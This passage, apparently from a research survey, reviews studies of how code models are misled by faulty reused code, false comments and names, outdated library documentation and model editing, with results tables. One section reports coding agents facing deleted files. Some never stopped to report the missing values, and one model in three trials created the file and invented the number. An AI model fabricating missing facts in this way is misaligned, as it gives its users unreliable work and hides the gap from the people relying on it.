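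In AdaptEval, renaming every identifier in the reused code lowered the share of tasks solved by at most 7.4% in relative terms, and raised it slightly for one model. This suggests that the disguised names probably had little effect on the CtxBugGen results, although CtxBugGen also disguised names in the class around the code.

Plain prompting did much worse in the Java projects that Rong and colleagues used. Given the Stack Overflow code and asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o produced code that passed the tests in 11.6% of 259 cases. Their full system, which summarises the original question, makes a plan and lists the methods that neighbouring code calls, reached 65.2% with the same model, or 49.8% without that list. Small mistakes have worse consequences in real projects than in a single class. Even with the full system, tests failed most often because the project no longer built.

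Security fixes are a harder test, because programmers often have to backport them, which means carrying a fix from one version of a program to another. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five backporting tools, some of which use language models. The best success rate was 85.2% when the fix needed no changes, but only 24.0% when it needed a different structure. In one case, the original fix added a setting to a data structure in Linux that didn't exist in the target, a version of Linux for the GrapheneOS phone system. A correct fix had to pass the setting through a chain of four functions instead, and even the best tool failed. The basic problem is the same as in CtxBugGen, since the fix is correct where it came from, but there is far more code to search and rewrite.

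### A planned test without instructions

*Evaluating LLMs on Java Code Snippet Adaptation Using a Mutation-Injection Framework* (Aman, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would fill several of these gaps but has no results yet. The researchers will take fragments of 3 to 20 statements from well-tested Java projects and apply one or more of nine kinds of change, such as renaming a variable, removing a check or swapping one library call for another. They will keep a changed fragment only if the project still compiles and at least one test fails. The model will then have to adapt the fragment "to fit the surrounding context", without being given a list of edits.

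Each model will see the fragment alone, with the surrounding method, or with the whole file. The whole file includes any callers within it, so the results should show how much seeing those callers helps. The researchers will also vary the number of changes, from one to four or more, to test whether changes that are easy separately become hard in combination.

To allow for valid alternative fixes, the researchers also plan to set aside cases where a model's code passes the tests but doesn't match the original at the changed point. Two people will judge a sample of these cases.

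The plan lacks CtxBugGen's check that a faulty fragment looks right by itself. Removing a check from the code or changing an operator may leave an obvious bug that would be wrong in any program. Unless the researchers separate these cases, a good score could mean only that models are good at ordinary debugging.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published CtxBugGen results for any model newer than Qwen3-Coder-Plus (July 2025), but more recent research tests related abilities. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) examines a problem similar to the mistake in the Snake game, where the model ignored a method that the class already had. It tests four models as coding agents on 75 series of five tasks in Python libraries, and reports that they still fall short in reusing a project's existing code.

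In *Large Language Models for Programming*, Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026) ran the test most similar to CtxBugGen's comparison with blanks. They collected faulty solutions to programming puzzles from seven people who had later corrected them. They asked three OpenAI models either to repair the faulty code with as few changes as possible or to solve the puzzle from scratch. Averaged over the 356 faulty solutions, GPT-5.1 succeeded about 89% of the time when repairing and 96% when starting from scratch. The much smaller GPT-5-nano succeeded 76% and 90% of the time. GPT-5.1 did slightly better when repairing than when starting from scratch only if the person's own correction had been tiny.

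Faulty code in the prompt can hurt a weak model's performance far more. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, a single potential bug in unfinished code cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B, a small early model, by more than half. The equivalent drop was 23% for the models in CtxBugGen and 7% for GPT-5.1 on the puzzles. Stronger models are probably harder to mislead, but the three tasks are too different for these figures to show a trend. On the puzzles, Stoica and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the code was wrong and asked it to change as little as possible, and the bugs were visible without any surrounding project. The models in CtxBugGen got no such warning, and most of their failures began with not noticing the fault.

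## Comments and names that contradict the code

In the adaptation experiments, the reused code was wrong and the class around it was right. With a false comment, the code works but the text describing it is wrong. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such text disturbs a model's reading of code by adding false descriptions to short Python programs and asking 17 language models what each program would return.

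The test covers a skill needed for editing, although the models didn't edit anything. A model that misreads what a function returns is likely to use the function wrongly, as in the retry that pauses for 25 minutes.

### What the models saw

The 1,279 questions come from two existing benchmarks. CRUXEval supplies 800 short functions that a language model wrote, all named `f`. LiveCodeBench supplies 479 questions about 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. Each question shows a function and a call to it, and the model has to predict the exact return value. Here is one of the LeetCode functions, with some names changed:

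```python
def minimum_cost(bits):
    cost = 0
    for k in range(1, len(bits)):
        if bits[k - 1] != bits[k]:
            cost += min(k, len(bits) - k)
    return cost
```

Wherever two neighbouring characters differ, the function adds the distance to the nearer end of the string. In `"0011"` this happens once, in the middle, so the function returns 2.

Lam and colleagues made several altered versions of each program. One version has false comments on the function header, loops, conditions, assignments and return statements. In paraphrase, they look like this:

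```python
def minimum_cost(bits):  # The input does not affect the result.
    cost = 0  # Only used for testing.
    # This loop is here for clarity and computes nothing.
    for k in range(1, len(bits)):
        if bits[k - 1] != bits[k]:  # Placeholder, remove later.
            cost += min(k, len(bits) - k)  # Redundant step.
    return cost  # Always returns zero.
```

GPT-4o wrote the comments. For each kind of statement, the researchers chose 20 that were plainly false but general enough to fit any program. Another version puts similar messages in print statements, such as `print("This loop changes nothing.")`. Python runs these lines, but they don't change what the function returns.

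A wrong hint is a single comment that gives an incorrect answer, such as `return cost  # The return value is 3`. The researchers produced these hints by showing GPT-4o the correct answer and telling it to write an incorrect one that still seemed to fit the code.

They also made a version with neutral names, in which `minimum_cost(bits)` becomes `f(Var_1)`. This removes true information without adding anything false. They ran every altered program to confirm that it still gave the right result.

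### How far accuracy fell

The models first had to answer directly, without writing out any working. Accuracy on the unaltered programs ranged from 35% to 72%, and the alterations cut it by an average of 23.2% in relative terms. That average includes one alteration with no false text, which combines neutral names, convoluted conditions and code that never runs. An earlier version of the paper gives separate figures, in percentage points:

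| Alteration | Drop on CRUXEval | Drop on LiveCodeBench | Drop on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False comments | 11.98 | 15.96 | 13.47 |
| False print statements | 12.28 | 14.95 | 13.28 |
| Wrong hints | 7.09 | 17.83 | 11.11 |
| Neutral names | 2.38 | 8.20 | 4.56 |
| Neutral names, convoluted conditions and dead code | 13.17 | 15.50 | 14.04 |

False comments did about as much damage as all the structural changes combined. False print statements did almost as much, so the problem isn't specific to comments.

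On the LeetCode programs, one wrong hint did slightly more harm than false comments throughout the function. These programs are harder to trace than the CRUXEval functions, and the models apparently relied more on a ready-made answer when it was hard to work one out themselves.

The averages combine models with very different results. On the LeetCode programs, wrong hints cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 74% to 42%, but false comments lowered it by only 7 points. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 28 points with false comments and by 20 with wrong hints. A model that is little affected by one kind of false text can therefore be strongly affected by another.

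Larger models usually lost less accuracy than smaller ones from the same family. With false comments, Qwen2.5-7B lost half its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B lost only 15%. But the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash lost more than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Neutral names barely changed scores on CRUXEval, where the functions already had an uninformative name. On LiveCodeBench, they lowered the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 by more than 16 points each. Lam and colleagues conclude that models depend heavily on meaningful names. Some of that drop could also have come from memorisation, because a function's name may help a model recall a LeetCode puzzle from its training data.

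The researchers also varied the number of false comments, from none to one in every available place. The Qwen models' accuracy fell gradually as false comments were added, and faster for the smaller models. Most real files probably have only one or two outdated comments among many accurate ones, so the drops in the table are likely larger than ordinary neglect would cause.

### Working through the code first

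Models did better when the prompt told them to trace the program step by step before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered programs rose from 69% to 92%. The average loss from the alterations fell from 23.2% to 13.8%.

The improvement was largest for wrong hints, where the average relative loss fell from about 20% to 6%. The loss fell from 24% to 15% for false comments, but only from 24% to 20% for false print statements. Print statements are part of what the program does, so a model that traces every line will copy their messages into its own reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B correctly counted the characters in a string but then answered with an empty list, because a print statement had described the return value as one.

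GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a function that collects numbers from its inputs as the keys of a dictionary. It traced the updates correctly and got the right result, but then concluded that the updates had no effect, repeating a false comment beside the line that performs them. Its reasoning never mentioned the comment, so someone checking it would have seen the contradiction but not its source.

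Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with a wrong hint when it had to find the length of the longest stretch of a list that alternates in a certain way. It worked out the correct answer, 4, but then gave 3, the number in the hint, as its final answer. Without the hint, it did the same calculation and answered 4.

In slides about the work, the researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. A model can be distracted by a false statement and lose track of the code, or it can accept a wrong answer and adjust its reasoning to support it. The final line of Claude's working looks like the second kind.

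### Telling the model to ignore comments

One possible remedy is to tell the model to ignore comments and anything else that isn't code. Lam and colleagues tested this instruction on three models, using the LeetCode programs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | How it answered | No false comments | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
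| DeepSeek-V3 | Directly | 67.78 | 39.74 | 41.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Step by step | 92.07 | 70.15 | 82.05 |
| GPT-4o | Directly | 64.51 | 45.72 | 45.93 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 94.36 | 87.47 | 89.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Directly | 54.91 | 47.95 | 48.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Step by step | 90.40 | 85.39 | 86.01 |

The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered directly. When they worked step by step, DeepSeek-V3 recovered more than half of the drop in its score, while the other two recovered much less. Even with both the instruction and step-by-step work, all three scored lower than they did on clean code.

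In an ordinary project, the same instruction would also make the model ignore accurate comments. This experiment could not measure that drawback because every comment in its programs was false.

### Reasoning models and a loop of self-doubt

The researchers separately tested three reasoning models from early 2025, giving each one attempt per question. OpenAI's o3-mini has adjustable reasoning effort, and they tried it at low and high settings. These are the results on the LeetCode programs:

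| Model | Correct, clean code | Correct, false comments | Correct, wrong hints | Average reasoning tokens, clean code | Average reasoning tokens, wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 94.4% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |

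The task itself was nearly solved by this point. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, also resisted the false text well, but they needed more than twice as much reasoning to reject a wrong hint. Extra reasoning effort helped o3-mini against false comments but made wrong hints more damaging. Evidently, a model can use extra reasoning to justify a hint as well as to check it.

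In 4 of the 479 questions, a wrong hint sent QwQ-32B into a loop of more than 32,000 tokens. In one that Lam and colleagues describe, the function looks for three numbers in a list, in order, where the middle one is the largest, and returns their smallest possible sum. The list was `[6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5]`, which contains no such three numbers, so the function returns −1. The hint gave the answer as 12.

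QwQ-32B calculated −1 and got the same result when it checked. After its reasoning turned to the hint, it repeated the calculation several more times and still got −1, but it no longer settled on that answer. It began searching for numbers that would add up to 12, and the 3, 4 and 5 in the list seemed to reinforce this search. Finally it wrote that it was confused and repeated "Hmm" for more than 12,000 tokens until it reached the limit.

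The researchers call this reasoning collapse and interpret it as an attempt to defend the hint and the correct calculation at the same time. In one transcript, they found that the total count of words such as "wait" and "perhaps" grew roughly with the square of the length. The collapse was rare even in this model. The increase in reasoning tokens was much more common and would make a model slower and more expensive to run.

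### When false comments did no harm

The results changed when the researchers reversed the task, giving the models a function and its output and asking for an input that would produce it. This test used only the CRUXEval functions. When models answered directly, false comments raised accuracy by an average of 4% in relative terms, and false print statements raised it by 1%. Wrong hints, which now suggested an incorrect input, lowered it by 20%.

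Many inputs can lead to the same output, so a question about inputs can have many correct answers, while a question about outputs has only one. A model asked for an input can often succeed by choosing one that makes the function do as little as possible. Comments stating that the code has no effect point the model towards such inputs.

In one example, the function takes a text and a list of rules. The rule `~` makes the text uppercase, `@` reverses it, and any other character is removed from the end of the text if it appears there. GPT-4o had to choose inputs that produce `HI~`. On the clean code, it chose the text `hi~` with the rules `~@`, which gives `~IH`. With the false comments, it wrongly reasoned that most operations did not affect the result, so it looked for rules that would leave the text alone and reached a correct answer.

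Lam and colleagues therefore don't count the improvement as better understanding. As in the earlier retry test, a wrong belief can go unnoticed if it happens to lead to an acceptable answer.

### From reading code to editing it

Predicting a program's output is an artificial task for anyone who can run the program. A coding agent could call `minimum_cost("0011")` and see that it returns 2, regardless of the comments. CodeCrash is a better model of an assistant that gets a single prompt, or of an agent that reads a function without running it. Agents read many more functions than they run, but the size of the drop in CodeCrash doesn't predict how many of their edits would fail.

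The comments are also much cruder than real ones. Few programmers would write that a function ignores its input when it obviously doesn't. A typical outdated comment gets one detail wrong, like the off-by-one error in Hoppscotch's documentation. Models might dismiss crude comments more easily, which would make the test too lenient, but the test also puts a false comment in every available place, which makes it too harsh. The wrong hints are more realistic because they are plausible and appear only once. They did comparable damage when models answered directly, so crudeness alone is unlikely to explain the results.

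A more serious difference is that a model can disprove a hint that the answer is 3 by tracing the function, but it cannot disprove the comment on `retry_delay` this way, because the evidence about the unit is in `reconnect`. Being able to check hints by tracing is probably why working step by step helped so much against them in CodeCrash. That benefit may not extend to false comments about units, purpose or how other code uses a function.

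The 17 ordinary models are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. For the reasoning models, the effect of false comments was already down to a few points in most cases. All the programs are short Python puzzles, so the results don't cover large projects, where a model has more to read and more reason to rely on descriptions.

CodeCrash treats the code as correct by definition, so a model that removed every comment before reading would not be misled by the false comments and hints. A model that edits code can't safely do this, because the code may be what needs to change.

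### Comments and bug fixing

Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, give the example of a function that contains only `return sorted(list)`. It is correct if the programmer wants capital and small letters sorted separately, but faulty if the programmer wants case ignored. Only a comment, or some other statement of purpose, can show whether there is a bug.

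The researchers tested how much comments help models repair code. They collected 116,372 pairs of faulty and corrected Java methods from changes made on GitHub between 2011 and 2017. Only about a fifth of the methods had comments, and many of these were poor, so the researchers removed them all and had GPT-3.5 write new ones. Each method got five sentences describing what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it, and what conditions hold before or after it runs.

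GPT-3.5 wrote these comments from the corrected version of each method. The researchers then put them above the faulty version to imitate a project with correct documentation and faulty code. They checked 400 of the comments by hand and rated their accuracy, with a median score of 4 out of 5.

They trained two small models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, on most of the pairs, once with comments and once without, and tested every version on 11,637 other methods. They also ran the same test on GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, without further training. The table shows how often each model's repair matched the programmer's exactly.

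| Model | Comments in training | No comments in test | Comments from corrected code in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | No | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | Yes | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | No | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Yes | 5.09% | 12.77% |
| GPT-4.1 | No extra training | 6.11% | 8.63% |

Accurate comments helped every model, and more than tripled CodeT5+'s score when it had also trained with them. The scores are low partly because exact-match scoring counts valid repairs as wrong if they are written differently, which is also a problem with CtxBugGen's resolution rate.

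The benefit is probably larger than a real project would see, because a comment written from the corrected code can give away the repair. For example, one faulty method created a buffer for a key but did not store it, and its comment described the method as ensuring that a buffer is available for that key. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could write comments this way in practice, because the corrected code doesn't exist before the repair. They wanted to find out whether good comments matter at all.

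The benefit disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the faulty code. With these comments, CodeT5+ scored 2.92% after training without comments and 2.67% after training with them, slightly below its scores when tested with no comments. DeepSeek-Coder's scores were also unchanged or slightly lower.

Unlike the comments in CodeCrash, these comments describe what the faulty code does, so they agree with the code but are wrong about what the programmer wants. A tool that looks for conflicts between comments and code would not flag them. Something similar happens when a programmer asks a model to document a project before anyone has found its bugs, because the new comments can make a mistake look intentional.

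The measured harm is only about a third of a percentage point, but models that repair only 3% of methods have little accuracy to lose, so a stronger model might lose more. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 only with comments from the corrected code. The study gives good evidence that a wrong comment doesn't provide the benefit of a correct one, but only weak evidence that it is worse than no comment.

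In one case, a Java method saved an answer and then recorded the answer's id in an event. The correct repair was to stop recording the id, but a model recorded the whole answer instead. The method's comment included the phrase "catches any exceptions to set in the event", and when the researchers deleted it, the model produced the correct repair. The phrase was accurate, since the corrected method does store exceptions in the event. Evidently, an accurate but awkward comment can also mislead a model, although one example can't show how often this happens.

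Both trained models gave the most weight to comments on how a method works, according to an analysis that estimates how much each input token contributed to the repair. These comments are also the most likely to become outdated, because programmers change a method's implementation more often than its purpose. When Vitale and colleagues trained and tested CodeT5+ without them, it still repaired 91% more methods than when it was trained and tested without any comments. Comments about purpose and use therefore offer much of the benefit and should stay accurate for longer.

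Training on code with bad comments seems to do less damage than the results so far might suggest. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on code with misplaced or absurd comments, among other kinds of corruption, and found that corrupted code could remain competitive as training data. This finding may not apply to editing, because it concerns what models learn from many examples, while a model editing one file may have only one comment to go on.

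Comments can also help or harm when a model translates code between programming languages. *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026) examines both effects and proposes COMMENTRA, a method that first tries a plain translation and adds comments only if that fails. This limits the model's exposure to bad comments, but only where failed translations can be detected.

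### Names that are actively wrong

CodeCrash removed helpful names but did not replace them with false ones. Unlike a neutral name such as `f`, a false name points a model towards a particular mistake. If the function in the retry example were called `retry_delay_seconds`, the name would mislead a reader even without a comment. It would also appear wherever the program calls the function, so it could mislead a model that had not read the function itself.

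In earlier research summarised in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that misleading names reduced performance more than random strings did. They tested models related to CodeBERT, a small early model for analysing code. The CodeCrash results for neutral names therefore probably understate how much false names can reduce performance, at least for weaker models.

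*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) examined how misleading names affect models when they choose between options, summarise code and complete it. In all three tasks, the names shifted the models' output towards what the names suggested. This is stronger evidence that the names misled the models than a drop in accuracy, which could also mean that the models were confused.

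The same study replaced one name at a time and compared the model's summaries with reference summaries. Changing a function name lowered the match most, followed by parameter names and then local variable names. Function names appeared only 1.11 times per program on average, so their influence did not come from repetition. The paper treats the link between the type of name and the size of the effect as an association, because the types also differ in how much they describe. The summarization task may also exaggerate the effect of function names, since a good function name is already a very short summary. In an edit, a wrong variable name next to the line that needs changing could matter more than a wrong function name.

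*Poisoned Identifiers* comes closer to editing. It is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, on deobfuscation, which means turning deliberately unreadable code back into code a person can follow. The unreadable code included a table of text strings containing wrong but plausible names, and the model carried such names over into the code it reconstructed. Deobfuscation is an unusual task, and the model had fewer other clues than it would in a normal project. Still, the model was writing new code, and a reader would have less reason to doubt the names in the tidy result than in the original.

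## Outdated API documentation and changed library versions

A comment usually becomes false when somebody edits the code next to it, but a library's documentation can become false without any change to the project, because the library's developers release a new version. When a new version changes the library's interface, or API (application programming interface), any older documentation in the prompt goes out of date, and so does the model's parametric memory, which is what it learned in training.

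### One change in pandas

The pandas method `DataFrame.append` added rows to a table. The library's developers deprecated it in version 1.4, meaning that it still worked but people should stop using it, and removed it in version 2.

```python
# Before pandas 2
sales = sales.append(row, ignore_index=True)

# pandas 2 (also works in older versions)
sales = pd.concat([sales, pd.DataFrame([row])], ignore_index=True)
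```

pandas 2 removed the `append` method for adding rows to a table, and `concat` replaces it. Suppose a model has to add a row in a project that uses pandas 2. If the prompt contains the current documentation but the model learned from older code, the model should follow the documentation. If the prompt contains a page from 2021 but the model knows about the change, it should rely on what it learned in training. If both the page and the model's knowledge are outdated, neither points to `concat`, and a call to `append` will stop the program with an error.

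Other library changes cause no error, which makes the problem harder to notice. Version 0.22 of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, raised the default number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100. Code written for the old default still runs, but its results change.

The newest documentation can be wrong for a project too. Version 2.1 of pandas renamed the method `applymap` to `map`, so an edit based on today's documentation fails in a project that still uses version 1.5. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 files in which projects list their libraries and found that many projects stay well behind the latest release.

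Old code also stays online, where models learn from it. Earlier research cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) found that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated API uses.

### When the facts are missing

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) controlled both what a model could remember and what it could read, so that they could separate the two sources. They invented four libraries, in Rust, Go, Python and JavaScript, and wrote rules for moving code from version 1 to version 2 of each. In the Python library, for example, `strict = True` becomes `mode = 'strict'`. Each migration covers three files and has 12 requirements that a program can check.

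When the models got only a description of the task, with no files, rules or tools, none of the 154 trials met any of the 12 requirements. When the prompt also contained the change log and the source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 requirements, and 213 met all 12.

Models could not have guessed these rules, so the zero mostly confirms that the setup didn't leak them. The prompt that included the rules also included the source code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the rules. A fifth invented library is a better test of guessing because its new names resemble common usage in Rust and Elm. Without being shown anything about it, models most often met 3 of the 12 requirements. Models can fill gaps by analogy with what they remember, but only where the library's designers happened to follow a familiar pattern.

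The researchers then used a real library, Pydantic, which checks that data has the right form. The models had to move two small applications from version 1 to version 2, and 79 tests checked the result. When the models saw no files, 32 of 36 trials passed exactly the same 53 tests. The researchers then renamed everything in the library, so that `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`. After the renaming, 66 of 70 trials, across seven model families, passed the same 24 tests.

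The tests that passed covered ordinary application code, while the others depended on the renamed rules. Any programmer who knew web applications but not this library might have passed the same 24, so the identical results don't show that the models work alike. They suggest that asking a second model is a poor way to get missing facts about a library, since it probably lacks them too.

### Guessing or stopping

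A model can write something in place of a fact it lacks. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by giving coding agents projects with eight groups of files. Each group depended on a number stored in one file, and the researchers deleted some of those files. In a typical trial, the only tests that failed were the four that depended on each missing number. When all eight numbers were missing, the sensible response was to stop and report that they were missing.

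Claude Opus did this in all eight of its trials, Claude Fable in six, Claude Sonnet in two and Claude Haiku in one. GPT-5, running in Codex, never did. In three trials, Haiku created a missing file and invented the number. With eight trials per model, the exact rates are imprecise, but the difference between Opus and GPT-5 is too large to be chance. The models also ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of that difference.

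The missing file here was at least noticeable, but a changed API often isn't. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar call that still runs gives it no reason to look. They did not test agents, but *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) offers some support. Eight models received a library and a short request to use it, and in 24% of trials the agent never opened the library. One model searched for function names it expected, so it missed features it didn't remember. More capable models used the library more.

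### When the document and memory disagree

The models had no prior knowledge of the invented libraries that could conflict with what they were told. To create such a conflict, Mohammadi and colleagues renamed only part of Pydantic and supplied the new names. With five items renamed, the models used the new name correctly for just 30% of them and mostly kept the old name for the rest. With ten, the correct share fell to 18%, and the old and new names appeared together in 35% of cases. Some models also invented a third name. Models evidently use supplied facts much better when they haven't already learned conflicting ones.

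*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same conflict with 270 real changes to popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023. The 11 models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, had earlier training data. Each had to write a short example using the changed API. The prompt contained either a brief note about the change or the note plus the full documentation.

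| | Note only | Note and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that used the new API at least partly | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Share of those answers that ran | 42.55% | 66.36% |

With full documentation, the models usually followed it when choosing a function but had more trouble with the details. Changes to an existing function, such as a new parameter, were the hardest, and only 58% of the answers that adopted them ran. A removed function or an entirely new one is easier to separate from what the model learned in training.

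In one failure, the documentation described `numpy.unique_values`, which was new in NumPy 2, but GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. Both functions exist, so the code probably ran correctly. It counts as a failure because the task was to demonstrate the new function, though an ordinary user might not have minded.

The execution figures also make the conflict between sources look larger than it is. Ashik and colleagues classified the 781 answers that used the new API but still failed to run under their best prompt, and 47.9% had errors unrelated to the API change, such as faulty syntax. In that prompt, they told the models to reason first and then check their answer against the documentation, which raised the share of answers that ran from 66% to about 74%.

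A model that believed every notice of a change would also follow false ones. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, had three small Llama 3 models solve programming exercises, then told them that a function or operator in their solution was deprecated. All three mostly kept using it. When the notice named a replacement, the largest model often used both the old function and the new one. The deprecations were made up, so a model that ignored them wrote code that worked in real Python. The experiment shows how strongly these models relied on memory, which can be useful when the context is false.

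The problem also occurs outside code. *Task Matters* (2025) found that when the text models were given contradicted what they had learned in training, they did worse on every kind of task that needed knowledge.

### Deliberately damaged documentation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, instead damaged the documentation and left the libraries unchanged. They used 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Each task showed a few lines of code and the output the finished code should produce, and the model had to supply the missing call. A search program added the five documentation pages that best matched the task.

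The table shows the relative change in the share of tasks solved, averaged over the four libraries. "Qwen" is Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, and "DeepSeek" is DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

| Damage | Qwen 32B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples deleted | −58% | −68% | −75% | −67% |
| Description deleted | 0% | +3% | −10% | −7% |
| Parameter list deleted | +3% | 0% | +1% | 0% |
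| `func_` added to the name in examples | −5% | −37% | −13% | −37% |
| `func_` added to the name in the text | −3% | −3% | −8% | −3% |
| Name replaced with a synonym in examples | −5% | −3% | −8% | −13% |
| Name replaced with a synonym in the text | −11% | −14% | −12% | −7% |
| Nonexistent parameter added | −2% | −6% | −2% | −4% |
| Parameters renamed | −13% | −14% | −10% | −5% |

Removing the examples from the documentation hurt performance by far the most, but the study's design exaggerates the effect. The researchers had built each task from an example in the documentation, so the intact page contained the answer. Without examples, the search program also found the right page much less often. When the researchers supplied the right page directly, Qwen 32B solved 56–84% of tasks without the examples and 79–90% with them.

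Among the false statements, a wrong name in an example did the most harm, though only for two of the models. Wrong parameters seem fairly harmless in the table, but the researchers changed them only in the text and left the examples correct, so a model could ignore the text and copy the correct call. An outdated page would normally have old parameters in both places, so these results probably understate the harm from real outdated documentation.

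An accurate example can also mislead. For 133 functions, Chen and colleagues supplied an example of a different use from the one the task needed. Deleting the example raised DeepSeek's score from 69% to 80% and Qwen 7B's from 66% to 78%. The models had copied the example without adapting it to their task, much as the models in CtxBugGen copied faulty code. Qwen 32B's score hardly changed.

The same damage to the documentation reduced performance less on pandas, which was more familiar to the models. A false `func_` prefix in the examples lowered GPT-4o mini's performance by 37% on the less common libraries but only 1% on pandas. A model relies less on documentation when it is familiar with a library, which protects it from bad documentation but also makes it less likely to follow good documentation that describes a change.

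### Benchmarks for particular versions

The models in those experiments are old, partly because Ashik and colleagues needed models that had not been trained on the changes. Cipollone and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their benchmark has about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three libraries for scientific computing. Depending on the question, the model must complete a call in real code, name a function from its description, or recall a function's parameters in a given version.

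GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same and 86.1 on those that had changed, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the most recent versions, but how close a version was to a model's training cutoff didn't explain it. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised the PyTorch scores of the three models tested with it, but the gap still widened with each release.

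Naming the version in the prompt changed the models' answers but did not make them more accurate, apparently because the models had not linked details to the right versions. Adding a description of the required function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for supplying documentation than it appears, because the comparison prompt contained only unfinished code, and much of the gain may have come from the description showing what the programmer wanted.

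When asked to list a function's parameters, the models generally gave parameters from another version in 6–14% of their answers. They rarely mixed up versions when choosing a function. For that task, they tended to choose common functions that exist in most versions, which can hide a lack of knowledge about the version in question.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) runs each model's code against the specified library version. Ashik and colleagues report that the best models solved 48–51% of its tasks. Even with web search, a coding assistant failed a task that required the mathematical function `torch.special.i0`, or `scipy.special.i0` if the project's PyTorch was too old to have it.

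Tests can miss deprecated calls because those calls still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored tasks in which both a current and a deprecated function were available. The best method for moving code to a new version succeeded in 80.49% of cases when deprecated calls counted as correct, and in 50.00% when they didn't. About 30% of cases therefore relied on deprecated calls, and this code would pass its tests today but break after a later upgrade.

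Libraries that change quickly cause more immediate failures. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-5.2 for a program using LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. The program could not start because three of the import lines gave locations that LangChain no longer uses. Of 100 files written by other models, including ones from Mistral and DeepSeek, 84 had at least one library error. Of the 228 errors in these files, 93 were wrong import locations and 17 were deprecated imports. Many of the rest, such as forgotten or unused imports, were unrelated to version changes. The researchers chose libraries known for frequent changes, so the error rate would be lower in most projects.

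### Editing what the model remembers

A developer could try to change what the model remembers instead of correcting it in every prompt. Full retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed model editing methods, which alter or supplement a small part of a trained model. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024), an early benchmark, tested whether these methods could teach a model an API update. It used invented updates because a later model might already have learned any real one.

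*Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven model-editing methods on three small models, using 140 invented changes to Python functions. One change made `max` return the position of the largest value as well as the value. A special version of Python enforced each change, so code that used the old form failed.

The models learned little from the edits. Afterwards, each model solved between 23% and 69% of the problems that it had always solved before and that are usually solved with the changed function. A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts passed. Many of these solutions avoided the function, for example by finding the largest value with a loop. With the three best methods, the models correctly used the changed function on only 13–19% of the problems where they had originally used it, and worked around it on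 another 19–31%.

Editing a model also damaged unrelated abilities. On problems that didn't involve the changed function, success fell from 100% to between 80% and 94% with the three best methods, and to as little as 28% with others. The worst results came from methods that find where the model seems to store a fact and rewrite the weights there, which are numbers set during training. Methods that keep the correction in a separate store did less harm. After several edits in a row, most combinations of model and method solved almost no problems. This is a serious drawback because NumPy alone made 104 API changes between versions 1.9 and 2.0.

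Changing basic Python functions is probably the hardest case, because `max` appears in training data far more often than any function from a specialised library. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* proposes a lighter kind of editing for deprecated functions in real libraries, where the model has less to unlearn.

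## Task descriptions that are wrong or contradict themselves

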